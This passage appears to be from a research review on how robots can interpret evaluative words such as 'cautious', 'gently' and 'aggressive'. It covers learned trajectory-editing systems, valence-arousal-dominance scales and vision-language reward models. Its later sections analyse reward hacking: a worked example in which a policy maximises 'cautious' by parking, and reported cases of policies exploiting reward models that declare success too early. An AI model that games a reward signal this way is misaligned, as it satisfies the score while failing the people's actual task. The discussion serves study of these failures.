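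The results don't show that people's use of adverbs depends on the starting point in the way Λ assumes. In the ball task, a program wrote the labels, and its thresholds already depended on the starting settings. A change of 1.5 in the ball's arrival time counts as "much" if the original time was 4, but only as the middle of three levels if the original time was 1. The model therefore learned a dependence that the researchers had put into the labels. In the puck task, paid workers compared two images and rated how much higher, lower or further to each side the puck had gone, so their judgements concerned position rather than manner.

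Spiegel and Konidaris mention "crack the egg gently" as a request a robot should understand, but they did not test it. They also point out that the robot must relearn Λ for each new skill, which people typically don't have to do with adverbs. And if the skill has no setting that changes how hard the robot hits the egg, no version of Λ can make the robot crack the egg more gently.

### One direction or a direction for each situation

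Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, one second behind the car ahead, and the passenger says "more cautious" three times. Under the fixed rule, each request subtracts 10 km/h from the speed and adds one second to the headway. Under the context-dependent rule, each request moves the speed halfway from its current value to 30 km/h and the headway halfway to three seconds.

| Number of requests | Fixed rule | Context-dependent rule |
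|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h, 1 s | 50 km/h, 1 s |
| 1 | 40 km/h, 2 s | 40 km/h, 2 s |
| 2 | 30 km/h, 3 s | 35 km/h, 2.5 s |
| 3 | 20 km/h, 4 s | 32.5 km/h, 2.75 s |

The first request has the same effect under both rules, so an experiment with a single correction could not distinguish them. After five requests, the fixed rule would have stopped the car, while the context-dependent rule would never slow it below 30 km/h. If the car had started at 20 km/h, the context-dependent rule would have sped it up to 25 km/h. That might be right on a fast road, where a slow car is a danger to others.

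Opposite words give another test. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is told "faster" and then "slower". If the words add and subtract 10 km/h, the car goes to 60 and back to 50. If each word changes the current speed by a fifth, the car goes to 60 and then to 48. An experiment could measure whether people expect "faster" followed by "slower" to restore the original behaviour.

A fixed direction in a learned space can still produce changes that depend on context. Suppose one coordinate counts how many times the gap between the car's speed and 30 km/h has halved. Speeds of 50, 40, 35 and 32.5 km/h then have the coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3, so equal steps in the space give shrinking steps in speed. Yang and colleagues' encoder could in principle learn such a coordinate, but their accuracy measure would not show this because it does not depend on the size of each difference.

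A fixed direction requires a consistent order. Suppose people judge B more cautious than A, C more cautious than B, and A more cautious than C, perhaps because they attend to speed in some pairs and to distance in others. No fixed direction can match all three judgements, because the three differences in score add up to zero and so can't all be positive. A function like Λ could, because it can send A to B, B to C and C back to A. If such cycles are common for "cautious", the hypothesis that a single direction orders trajectories would fail, even though each comparison might make sense separately.

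Some words may also lack a single direction in simple behavioural measures. Bector and colleagues placed the states that their robot arm expresses on two scales. Commitment is how strongly the arm moves towards or away from its goal, and vigilance is how much of its motion goes into checking and gathering information. Pure confidence is at (1, −1), pure fear at (−1, 1) and pure hesitance near (0, 0). For a confident arm to become more hesitant, its position on these scales must shift towards (−1, 1), while a fearful arm's must shift the opposite way. A model with one direction for "hesitant" would need another coordinate, such as closeness to the centre, to represent both changes.

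Repeated requests are also ambiguous. Hirota and colleagues assume that a user tends to choose the phrase that best matches the difference between the current trajectory and the one the user wants. If so, a third "more cautious" means that the robot still hasn't gone far enough, but doesn't specify how far it should go. The robot could respond by taking a larger step, though neither rule in the table would make it do so.

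More information about the situation can reduce this ambiguity. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model uses the user's words, the car's planned trajectory and the user's physical correction to identify which features matter and propose a change to the reward. If someone says "be careful" while steering away from a cyclist, the system could infer that distance from cyclists matters more than speed. If the person touches the brake instead, the same words would suggest a different change.

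### From words to new trajectories without a shared space

A robot can also change its motion in response to a word without representing the word as a direction. *LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) trains a network that maps the original trajectory, the positions and images of nearby objects, and a command to a new trajectory. Like Λ, this mapping can produce different changes for the same words in different situations.

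A program generated all 100,000 of their examples. For each command, a hand-written function defined a field of forces that changed the trajectory's shape or speed. Words such as "very" and "a bit" could change the field's strength. The commands concerned absolute position ("stay on the left"), speed ("go faster") and distance from objects ("walk closer"). The network therefore learned from the researchers' definitions of these words, as Yang and colleagues' encoder did.

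Ten people then tried LATTE with their own commands, 48% of which contained words that were not in the training data. People judged the new trajectory better in 46% of cases and worse in 24%. For commands that used the training vocabulary, the figures were 66% and 8%. The pretrained language model therefore helped with unfamiliar words, but not enough to make up for the narrow training vocabulary.

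*OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this training by having a general language model write a plan and then a short Python program that changes the positions and speeds along the trajectory. A separate step can smooth the result and keep the robot away from obstacles. The user sees the old and new trajectories, reads an explanation of the code and can ask for corrections.

Thirty people, half of them robotics experts, took part in the evaluation. One person could refine each trajectory with feedback, and a different person then rated how well it matched the command. An average of 81.4% of trajectories received 4 or 5 out of 5. OVITA did better than LATTE in a similar comparison but was slower, taking about 12.3 seconds per command compared with 3.2 for LATTE.

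Writing code can also avoid the problem of close opposites, because the model only has to choose between adding and subtracting a number. This problem came up in an analysis of LATTE's failures that Maurya and colleagues cite.

The code also shows how the model interpreted a word. When a user told a robot to drive very close to a French bulldog, the model moved the end point of the trajectory next to the dog. When the user said the end point should stay the same, the model moved the points in between instead, with a stated distance of 0.2. For "cautiously", the code would show which measures the model had chosen and how much it had changed them. But OVITA can misread vague terms such as "very" or "relatively slower", and "cautiously" is at least as vague.

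Feedback could apply to either the original trajectory or the current one, so Maurya and colleagues also let the user choose. If a user says "more cautious" three times and chooses "current" each time, the changes accumulate. If the user chooses "original", the system adds each new request to the earlier instruction and starts again from the first trajectory. The three requests could then produce one large change or little more than the first request did, depending on how the language model handles the repetition.

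The model can also set the parameters of a motion. *Language Movement Primitives* (Dai, Christie and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which a spring-like force pulls the robot's arm towards its goal and a set of weights shapes the path. A vision-language model breaks the task into steps and chooses the weights for each one. On 31 household tasks, such as wiping a plate, the robot succeeded in 54% of trials without feedback and 65% with up to three rounds of verbal corrections. A method in which a language model wrote code for the whole trajectory succeeded in 35%.

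These tasks test whether the robot can do what someone asks, but not whether it can do it in a particular manner. The formula contains a constant for overall speed, but the model sets only the weights and the height and orientation of the end point, so it could follow even "slowly" only by changing the weights. This seems possible, because when a new obstacle appeared during a movement, the model mainly raised the arm's path but also changed the weights in a way that slowed the arm's progress. That resembles caution, although no instruction asked for it. The model failed more often with relative instructions such as "10 cm to the left", which suggests it may also struggle with comparative words.

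Methods that write code or set parameters can be useful without supporting the hypothesis. If a language model slows a robot in response to "more cautious", it has connected the word to behaviour, but this doesn't show that a direction in the model represents the word. Consistency is also harder to check with these methods, because a language model may write different code for the same request on another day, whereas a vector for "more cautious" stays the same until someone retrains the model.

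### Evaluative words and human raters

Most of these results concern words such as "faster", "higher" and "closer", whose meaning depends mainly on one measure. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) adds force, which matters for "gently". In its user study, people spoke to a robot helping them with physical tasks, and a language model changed the position, speed or force of the planned motion. Each task again focused on one of these measures.

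Bector and colleagues come closer to testing an evaluative word by comparison. They asked people to name the state that an arm motion expressed, and also showed them pairs of motions that differed in one measure, such as pausing, retreating or trembling. People significantly preferred one of the two as the more intense expression of the intended state, so changing a single measure can make an arm look more hesitant or more fearful. These pairs could be used to train a model like that of Yang and colleagues, with labels from human judgement instead of a formula.

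In driving, recent studies compare whole styles. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a driving policy that takes style instructions. Human evaluators watched clips of the policy driving the same scenario under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They consistently noticed higher speeds, shorter following distances and more decisive acceleration under the aggressive instruction. But they judged whether each clip matched its intended style, which is easier than choosing a word for an unlabelled clip or saying which of two clips is more aggressive.

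*PersonaDrive* (2026) measures differences between styles in a driving agent that looks up examples of human driving in the requested style. From the conservative to the aggressive style, average speed rose by 19.8% and acceleration by 24.9%, while a comfort score fell by 15.7%. SimLingo, another driving model, was given only the name of the style. It drove 6.2% faster in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, but its acceleration showed no clear order across styles.

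## Placing words and motions on shared emotional scales

A system trained on comparisons needs new labels for most new words. Another approach places every word and motion on the same few scales, such as unpleasant to pleasant and calm to excited. Researchers have collected ratings on such scales for tens of thousands of words, so a robot that can place its own motion on them could respond to words it was not trained on.

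### From the semantic differential to a lexicon

The scales come from the semantic differential, a method that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. People rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "brave–cowardly" or "large–small". In one early study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. Factor analysis then groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together into a smaller number of dimensions. Osgood's group found three main ones, which were evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). These dimensions are a finding rather than part of the method, which *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967) presents as a general technique.

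Albert Mehrabian and James Russell later adapted these dimensions to emotions. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, arousal is how active or excited it is, and dominance is how much power or control it involves.

*Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) presents the National Research Council Canada (NRC) VAD lexicon, which scores 20,007 English terms on those three qualities. People saw four words at a time and chose the ones with the most and the least of a quality. Choosing A as the most pleasant and D as the least ranks five of the six pairs, all except B and C. Each word appeared in eight groups of four, and at least six people judged each group. A word's score is the share of judgements that chose it as highest minus the share that chose it as lowest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a word chosen as highest in 24 of 48 judgements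 and lowest in 6 has a difference of 0.375 and a score of 0.69.

When Mohammad randomly split the answers into halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.95 for valence and 0.90 for arousal and dominance. But his scores correlated less with those from an earlier survey that used ordinary rating scales, at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. A word's dominance score therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

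*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extended the list to 55,001 words and phrases. Raters were told to consider a word's main sense, so "aggressive" gets the same score whether it describes a tumour, an investor or a driver. About 95% of the raters of the new terms lived in the United States. Mohammad describes the scores as common perceptions, not correct answers.

### Teaching a robot the scales

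*Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion* (Sripathy, Bobu et al., 2022) uses the lexicon to make robots carry out tasks in an emotional style. A small neural network f takes a trajectory τ, a series of positions and the time between them, and predicts the valence, arousal and dominance a person would see in it, each from −1 to 1. The network processes each point separately before combining the results, so it can use the order of events only to the extent that individual points indicate it.

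The target e is the word's position on the same three scales. The system looks up single words in the lexicon, and for sentences it uses BERT, with further training on 10,000 sentences that people had rated. The style cost is the squared distance between the motion and the word:

C_style(τ, e) = ‖f(τ) − e‖²

The robot then looks for the trajectory with the lowest total cost:

C(τ) = C_base(τ) + α · C_style(τ, e)

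C_base measures how efficiently the trajectory completes the task, and α sets how much style matters. Suppose the target is (1, 1, 1), close to "joy". Trajectory A has a base cost of 3 and predicted scores of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), so its style cost is 0.56. Trajectory B has a base cost of 2 and predicted scores of (0.2, 0, 0.2), so its style cost is 2.28. B has the lower total cost when α is 0.5 (3.14 against 3.28), but A has the lower total when α is 1 (3.56 against 4.28).

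A distance behaves differently from a projection. If a robot maximises a projection, more is always better, whereas here overshooting the target costs as much as falling short by the same amount. "Uneasy" and "terrified" can therefore have separate targets in the same general direction. The two scores are still related, because the difference between a trajectory's style costs for two words depends only on its projection onto the line between them:

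‖f(τ) − e₁‖² − ‖f(τ) − e₂‖² = −2 f(τ) · (e₁ − e₂) + constant

To train the network, the robot generates trajectories for a batch of targets, a person labels each one on the three scales, and training reduces the squared difference between the labels and the network's predictions. The first targets are random. For later batches, Sripathy and colleagues filtered the lexicon to 1,672 common emotion words and chose the set of targets S that minimises

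Σ_i min ‖e_i − l‖²

where e_i is the position of word i, and the minimum is over every point l that is either in S or among the labels already collected. In other words, each emotion word should have a labelled trajectory nearby. This favours crowded parts of the space that have few labels so far. The robot can't know in advance what label a person will give, so the method assumes that it will match the target.

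### Simulated trials and a user study

Sripathy and colleagues first used formulas in place of people, such as one that computed dominance from the average height of a robot's head. They ran the tests on a simple vacuum robot in a two-dimensional world and a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot that had to walk around obstacles. They compared the shared scales with two methods that learned a separate cost function for each emotion, using sets of two, four or six emotions. Each of the 108 runs had four rounds of 20 labelled trajectories.

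The shared scales learned faster than the method that asked about one emotion per trajectory, and the advantage grew with the number of emotions. With six emotions, that method has only about 13 labels for each, while every label on the shared scales helps with all six. A third method, which received a score for every emotion on every trajectory, did no better than the shared scales, even though it used 480 numbers for six emotions and they needed 240.

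However, these trials favoured the shared scales, because the simulated person identified an emotion by finding the nearest one in valence, arousal and dominance. This assumes that those three numbers fully describe an emotion. The trials show how efficient the method is under that assumption, but not whether the assumption holds for people.

Twelve people then taught the vacuum robot, each labelling 40 trajectories in 30 to 40 minutes. Afterwards they judged new trajectories meant to express sadness, joy, fear, confidence, anger and patience, emotions the system had not explicitly queried during training. People recognised all six significantly more often than chance, both as their first choice and among their top two. They could also tell each emotion from its opposite, and their accuracy varied less between emotions on this task than when they picked the exact emotion out of six.

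This is good evidence that people can teach the scales quickly and that a robot can then express emotions it was not taught by name. It is weaker evidence for words with an unfamiliar meaning. The researchers chose the six emotions partly because many words lie near them, and the query method favours the same crowded regions, so the network probably had labelled examples close to each test emotion.

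Each person judged a robot trained on their own labels, so the study did not test whether strangers would agree. People may disagree somewhat, since two users' "angry" robots moved faster, jumped more and waved their arms more than a third user's. Personal labels suit a household robot with one owner, but a public standard for "aggressive" would need labels from many people.

### Different behaviour with similar scores

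Two words with the same three scores have the same style cost for every trajectory, so the robot will treat them as synonyms. Sripathy and colleagues give the example of fear and disgust, which have similar scores because both are unpleasant, active and low in dominance. Some of the words "cautious", "timid", "aggressive" and "confident" may also have similar scores, even though each calls for different behaviour.

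The scales overlap, which makes such collisions more likely. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, re-analysed the first version of the lexicon and found that valence and dominance correlated at 0.49. Two new dimensions, each a weighted mix of the original three, accounted for 90.9% of the variance. Dodds and colleagues named them good–bad and gentle–aggressive, and also described a safe–dangerous scale that runs diagonally between them.

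The names of these scales suggest that they would suit words such as "aggressive" and "cautious". The table applies the published weights to the corners of the space that Sripathy and colleagues used to choose their test emotions. The emotions lie only approximately at these corners, so the broad pattern matters and the exact values do not.

| Emotion | Valence, arousal, dominance | Good (+) or bad (−) | Aggressive (+) or gentle (−) | Dangerous (+) or safe (−) |
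|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1, 1, 1 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.01 |
| Anger | −1, 1, 1 | −0.53 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Fear | −1, 1, −1 | −1.49 | 0.45 | 1.37 |
| Confidence | 1, −1, 1 | 1.49 | −0.45 | −1.37 |

Joy scores nearly as high for aggression as anger, because the scale mostly combines arousal and dominance. Fear and anger get nearly the same score for danger, although a frightened agent usually backs away and an angry one may attack. The danger scores describe what a word brings to mind, not how much risk an agent takes. Confidence has the highest score for goodness, so a robot aiming for "confident" may mostly be aiming for whatever people find pleasant.

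"Cautious" could belong at either high or low arousal. When its target was "afraid", Cassie took what the researchers call "a few cautious steps back" before going on. Fear is high in arousal, but people who watched Zhou and colleagues' robot arm used "careful" and "cautious" for slow motions, which suggest low arousal. A lexicon gives "cautious" one position, so it can't represent both nervous and deliberate caution.

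The dominance scale also combines qualities that matter separately for these words. Its description in the second version of the lexicon includes both power and competence. An agent with high confidence and low ability, which is one way to be reckless, could therefore get the same middling dominance score as an agent with low confidence and high ability, which Zhou and colleagues linked to "deliberate". Only the valence and arousal scores could then distinguish the two.

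Older research also found meaning beyond the three dimensions. Tzeng's *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces* analysed ratings of personality, where words such as "cautious" are common. Osgood's dimensions dominated, but four others, unrelated to them, were still clearly interpretable as descriptions of personality. A system that kept only valence, arousal and dominance would lose all four.

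Sripathy and colleagues' method also leaves out the robot's surroundings. Its network receives only the robot's trajectory, so passing close to a child gets the same style score as making the same movement in an empty room. The base cost and other constraints can keep the robot from hitting anything, but they don't change with the word. Reducing "Keep well back from the stove" to three numbers would lose the reference to the stove, which is the most important part of the instruction.

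A designer could add a fourth scale for distance, but the lexicon has no scores for distance, so someone would have to collect them. The right distance also depends on the task. Darnell, in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, found a related problem with the semantic differential. A scale that separates good from bad for one concept may not do so for an unrelated one. For example, speed may be good in a delivery robot but bad in a robot carrying soup.

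Fixed scales therefore seem better suited to moods, such as "cheerful" or "nervous", than to words that involve risk, such as "cautious" and "reckless". For moods, fixed scales have an advantage over the learned spaces of the previous section because their labels are shared and many words have already been rated on them.

### Scales computed from movement

Some scales describe movement itself rather than the emotion it suggests. Laban effort, a system from dance, describes whether a movement is strong or light, sudden or sustained, direct or indirect, and free or controlled. Robot designers have used it for the paths of mobile and flying robots. "Gently" seems easier to express as light and sustained than as a combination of valence and arousal.

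Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *PAMoR*, kept the emotional scales but calculated them from a humanoid robot's posture and movement, without human labels. Their valence score rises when the robot spreads its arms, stands taller and leans back, and their arousal score rises with speed and acceleration. These choices follow research showing that people tend to see positive feelings in open postures and high arousal in fast movement. Each measure has equal weight because that research doesn't establish how much each should count.

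The robot's motion followed the requested valence and arousal closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on each scale. But the researchers measured the result with the same formulas they had used to define the scales, so only human judges could show whether the motion conveyed the emotion.

Twelve people watched videos of actions such as walking and clapping, each beside a neutral version of the same action, and chose from eight emotions. They chose the intended emotion in 38% of trials, against 12.5% expected by chance, and their wrong answers tended to be similar emotions. When Pan and colleagues instead put the emotion in a text prompt for another model, as in "punch happily", people identified it no better than chance. The text in the training data named actions but never their manner, so the model had no examples to learn "happily" from. Measured scales can therefore supply information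 about manner that written descriptions leave out.

How easily observers recognise an emotion can depend on the action. In an earlier study of human actors, cited by Pan and colleagues, observers recognised anger in every throwing trial but in only 25% of walking trials. This is another reason to judge an evaluative word within one kind of action. PAMoR's formulas could also confuse caution with sadness, since a robot that crouches and moves slowly to protect a fragile object would score low in both valence and arousal, as "sad" does.

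Other recent projects use emotional scales less or not at all. *Emo-H2A* (2026) drives a robot's face from a language model's internal states, without a separate step to classify the emotion. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier system, GenEM, in which GPT-4 describes how a person would respond to an instruction, then turns that description into robot behaviour. In *ELEGNT*, Hu (2025) designed movements for a lamp-like robot to express intention, attention and attitude as well as emotion, and found that the movements had the strongest effect in social tasks. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) covers a single quality, hesitancy, with a dataset of robot motions taught by dancers.

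## Using a word's direction as a reward

Fixed emotional scales need a lexicon and a network trained on people's labels. With an image-text model such as CLIP, a developer needs neither, because the model already places pictures and sentences in one space. The developer can embed the sentence "a car driving cautiously" and reward a policy whenever the embedding of the camera image is close to it. The sentence's vector then shapes the behaviour it is supposed to describe, so the policy can learn to exploit any error in the score.

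### Similarity to a described state

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP this way without any further training. Their basic reward is the cosine similarity between the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They also proposed a refinement, goal-baseline regularisation, which adds a neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot":

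R = 1 − ½‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here, s, g and b are the vectors of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1. L is the line through b and g, proj_L(s) is the point on that line closest to s, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

With α = 0, the formula reduces to cosine similarity. Because s and g have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2 s·g, so R = s·g.

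With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts. If t is that position, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, then

R = 1 − ½(1 − t)²‖g − b‖²

This score peaks at the goal, and overshooting lowers it as much as falling short does, as with the distances that Sripathy and colleagues used. The formula therefore rewards reaching a described state. That suits kneeling, since a robot that is already kneeling has nothing more to do. A projection would suit "cautious" better, because caution comes in degrees.

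For values of α in between, let p be the distance from the image to the line. The general formula is

R = 1 − ½[(1 − t)²‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)²p²]

Raising α reduces the weight of everything that lies off the line, such as the colour of the floor.

### The gap between images and text

CLIP's training only makes a picture's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. Image and text vectors still occupy separate regions of the space, so even a perfect picture of a kneeling robot has a vector far from that of the sentence describing it.

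Suppose the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the goal and 0.23 to the baseline. The squared distance from image to goal is then 1.5. The image's position along the line through the goal and baseline accounts for only 0.08 of this, and the other 1.42 lies off the line. The off-line part lowers every image's score by an amount that varies with lighting, background and camera angle, so it can change how the images rank. A small change in it can outweigh the difference between kneeling and standing, which is a reason to expect a higher α to help.

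The gap can also put the peak out of reach. An image reaches t = 1 only when its similarity to the goal exceeds its similarity to the baseline by 1 − g·b, which is 0.2 in this example. An image with a difference of 0.02 sits at t = 0.55, and one with 0.06 sits at t = 0.65. The score keeps rising within that range, so the formula rewards "more of" the quality, but only because no image gets near the goal. If the two sentences had a similarity of 0.97, the peak would come at a difference of 0.03. The image with 0.06 would then overshoot to t = 1.5 and score below an image with half the difference. The wording of the baseline can therefore affect whether a more cautious-looking scene earns more reward.

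### Eight poses

In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with α = 0 to hold eight poses, each described in one sentence. For each pose, they took the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one of the researchers judged 100 of its attempts. An attempt succeeded if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time.

Kneeling, standing up, raising both arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position succeeded in every attempt. "Hands on hips" succeeded in 64% of attempts, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" never did. The researchers suspect that balancing on one leg may be impossible for a simulated body with round feet. "Hands on hips" and "arms crossed" look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not detect such small differences. Higher values of α did not fix any of the three.

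The successes also depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Model size mattered even more. The robot knelt every time when trained with the largest public CLIP model, but never with three smaller ones. The match between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it was little help in predicting the size at which training would start to work.

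These results barely address the manner of an action. "Kneel gently" and "kneel abruptly" end in the same pose, and a single picture hardly shows speed. The reward may even favour abruptness, since the robot receives it at every moment and gets the most by reaching the pose quickly. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that video encoders could extend the method beyond goal states.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) made the focus on states explicit. They compared each image with the intended goal and a list of other goals, turned the similarities into probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 if the intended goal's probability passed a threshold. When they trained agents to open phone apps, a description of the resulting screen worked better than the command "open" followed by the app's name. They think this is because CLIP learned from captions,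 which describe what a picture shows. Because the threshold makes the reward all-or-nothing, a barely cautious drive and a very cautious one could earn the same reward.

### Multiplying a change in the image by a change in the text

Another formula, called ZeST, works with differences on both sides. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

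r_i = (F(s_i) − F(s_0)) · (L(x) − L(x_0))

F(s_0) is the vector of the first image in the episode, and F(s_i) is the vector of the current image. L(x) is the vector of the instruction, such as "open microwave", and L(x_0) is the vector of its opposite, "close microwave". The reward is high if the change from F(s_0) to F(s_i) is in the same direction as the change from L(x_0) to L(x).

Subtracting one image from another cancels any constant offset between images and text, and prevents a scene that already looks "open" from producing reward before the robot moves. Within a single episode, though, the first image and both sentences stay fixed, so ZeST ranks that episode's images exactly as a plain projection onto L(x) − L(x_0) would.

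Like the pose rewards, ZeST gives a careful arm and a careless one the same final score if their first and last images match.

Adeniji and colleagues plotted ZeST and two scores from video-trained models over expert demonstrations of robot tasks. All three were noisy, and none rose smoothly as the expert progressed. The researchers concluded that training on such rewards alone was unlikely to give stable results, so they used them only for pretraining. Their main method scored images with R3M, a model trained to predict whether an instruction explains the change between two video frames. They weighted this score at 10% and a reward for exploring new situations at 90%. After pretraining, they trained the robot on a hand-written reward for the actual task.

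On most tasks, this pretraining matched or beat pretraining on exploration alone. But one control raises doubts about how much the meaning of the words contributed. When the researchers left out the exploration reward, pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare helped the robot learn to pick up a cup about as much as pretraining on relevant instructions. The relevant instructions helped more than Shakespeare only when combined with the exploration reward.

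### Driving rewards built from contrasts

"Drive safely" describes no particular final state, so it is a closer test of evaluative words. *LORD* (2024) assumes that bad outcomes are more concrete than good ones, so its reward is 1 minus the similarity between the scene and a description of an undesired outcome, here a collision. It reports better driving with this reward than with one based on a desired goal.

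Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, combined both kinds of description:

R = ½ sim(image, positive sentence) − ½ sim(image, negative sentence)

This reward is a projection onto the difference between the embeddings of two sentences, multiplied by a constant, so it has the form the hypothesis requires. It has no peak at a goal and can keep rising. The positive sentence was "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the negative one was "two cars have collided with each other on the road". CLIP-type models handle negation badly, and the positive sentence contains one, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks.

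The researchers rescaled this score from a window between −0.03 and 0. Within that window, the two similarities differed by at most 0.06, so the signal is weak. At the upper end, zero, the image is equally similar to both sentences, so a clear road could receive the top rescaled score without being more similar to "the road is clear" than to the sentence describing a crash.

Huang and colleagues compared several rewards in CARLA, a driving simulator. Training episodes ended after a collision, after leaving the lane, after 90 seconds of near-standstill or after three kilometres. These are the results at the end of training:

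| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocamonde and colleagues' method, "a car is driving safely" | 0.15 | 7.5 | 16% |
| *LORD* | 0.08 | 4.9 | 9.5% |
| *LORD* plus a reward for speed | 18.1 | 817 | 92% |
| Huang and colleagues | 17.4 | 1,780 | 68% |

Cars trained on text alone barely moved. *Sky-Drive* (2025), which describes a simulation platform that includes Huang and colleagues' method, says these earlier rewards led to "overly cautious behavior". But the low speeds don't prove that the language scores favoured standing still. A reward with no language that only penalised collisions also left the car almost motionless, at 0.01 km/h. A score that is too flat or noisy to learn from could have the same effect.

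Huang and colleagues' own car did much better, and in later tests on ten fixed routes it reached its destination 93% of the time. Its training reward was more than the contrast between sentences, however. The rescaled contrast, a number c from 0 to 1, set a target speed, and the reward for speed was

1 − |v − c·v_max| / v_max

where v is the car's speed and v_max the maximum. The researchers multiplied this by terms for staying in the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and driving steadily. The speed term reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the car matches the target, whether c is high or low. Training thus had no direct reason to raise the language score, which acted more like a speed limit that fell when the scene looked dangerous. The good results support using a word's direction as one input to a hand-designed reward. They say little about a policy trained to go as far along the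 direction as it can.

### How standing still can maximise "cautious"

Suppose a developer rewards a car by its projection onto the direction "driving cautiously" minus "driving recklessly". On recorded drives, careful driving at 30 km/h scores 0.6 per second and reckless driving at 60 km/h scores 0.2. The score ranks every pair of recordings correctly. But no recording shows a parked car, which scores 0.9 because nothing near it is moving and every gap is wide.

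A policy trained on this score will learn to park instead of driving. People would not call that cautious driving, because they judge caution by comparison with other cars that are going somewhere. The recordings contained only such cars, so the developer never had to state that the car must be going somewhere, and the score does not include this condition.

An obvious repair is to add a reward for speed. The table shows the total reward per second for three sizes of this bonus.

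| Bonus per km/h | Parked | Careful, 30 km/h | Reckless, 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.012 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Careful driving earns the highest reward only if the bonus is between 0.010 and about 0.013. With a smaller bonus the car stays parked, and with a larger one it drives recklessly. The two versions of *LORD* in CARLA reached similar extremes, one almost stationary and the other fast and prone to collisions.

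The amount of training matters too. Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from where it started. Luo and colleagues use the standard result that the best policy with this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by exp(r/k), where r is the behaviour's reward and k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the car initially parks in 1% of episodes, drives carefully in 59% and drives recklessly in 40%, and the speed bonus is zero.

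| Penalty strength k | Parked | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

With the stronger penalty, careful driving becomes more common and reckless driving almost disappears, so a developer who tracks only those two behaviours would call the training a success. With the weaker penalty, the car nearly always parks. The direction for "cautious" is the same in every row, so optimisation alone caused this drift.

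### False positives in practice

General vision-language models that answer questions about videos can replace CLIP's similarity score, but a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) asked such a model whether a robot had completed its task and used the answer as the reward. On the Assemble-Nut task, the reward rose during training although the robot never succeeded. The model often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the situations in which it did so.

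*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model rewarded failure by giving full marks to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It also gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, which discourages behaviour that works.

A stricter threshold can reduce the first kind of error. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model's yes-or-no verdicts were too often "yes". Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially cut the false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts. This helps when the model's confidence is low, but it would not help with the parked car, which scores high with no sign of uncertainty.

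Baumli and colleagues found that the CLIP reward and true success rose together throughout training, with a steady gap between them but no over-optimisation. The agents' goals were to find or lift objects and to open apps, which leave less room for interpretation than "safe" or "cautious".

### Trained reward models

By 2026, researchers were training reward models specifically on robot data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body and from people. The model, also called Robometer, takes an instruction and a video, and estimates the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. If it receives a second video, it also predicts which of the two better fulfils the instruction.

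The training labels for these outputs concern whether the robot did the task. In expert demonstrations, the progress target is the fraction of the recording that has passed. For comparisons, the researchers paired successes with failures, correct tasks with wrong ones, and normal videos with partly reversed ones. They also reduced every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. This is sensible for judging success, but it removes most information about overall speed, which strongly affected whether people called a robot arm "careful". Robometer also receives no contact-force data, which would matter for "gently", and has no output for safety.

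The model is more accurate than its rivals for its intended purpose. The researchers collected 976 recordings in scenes that none of the models had trained on, and tested how well each model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ |
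|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 |
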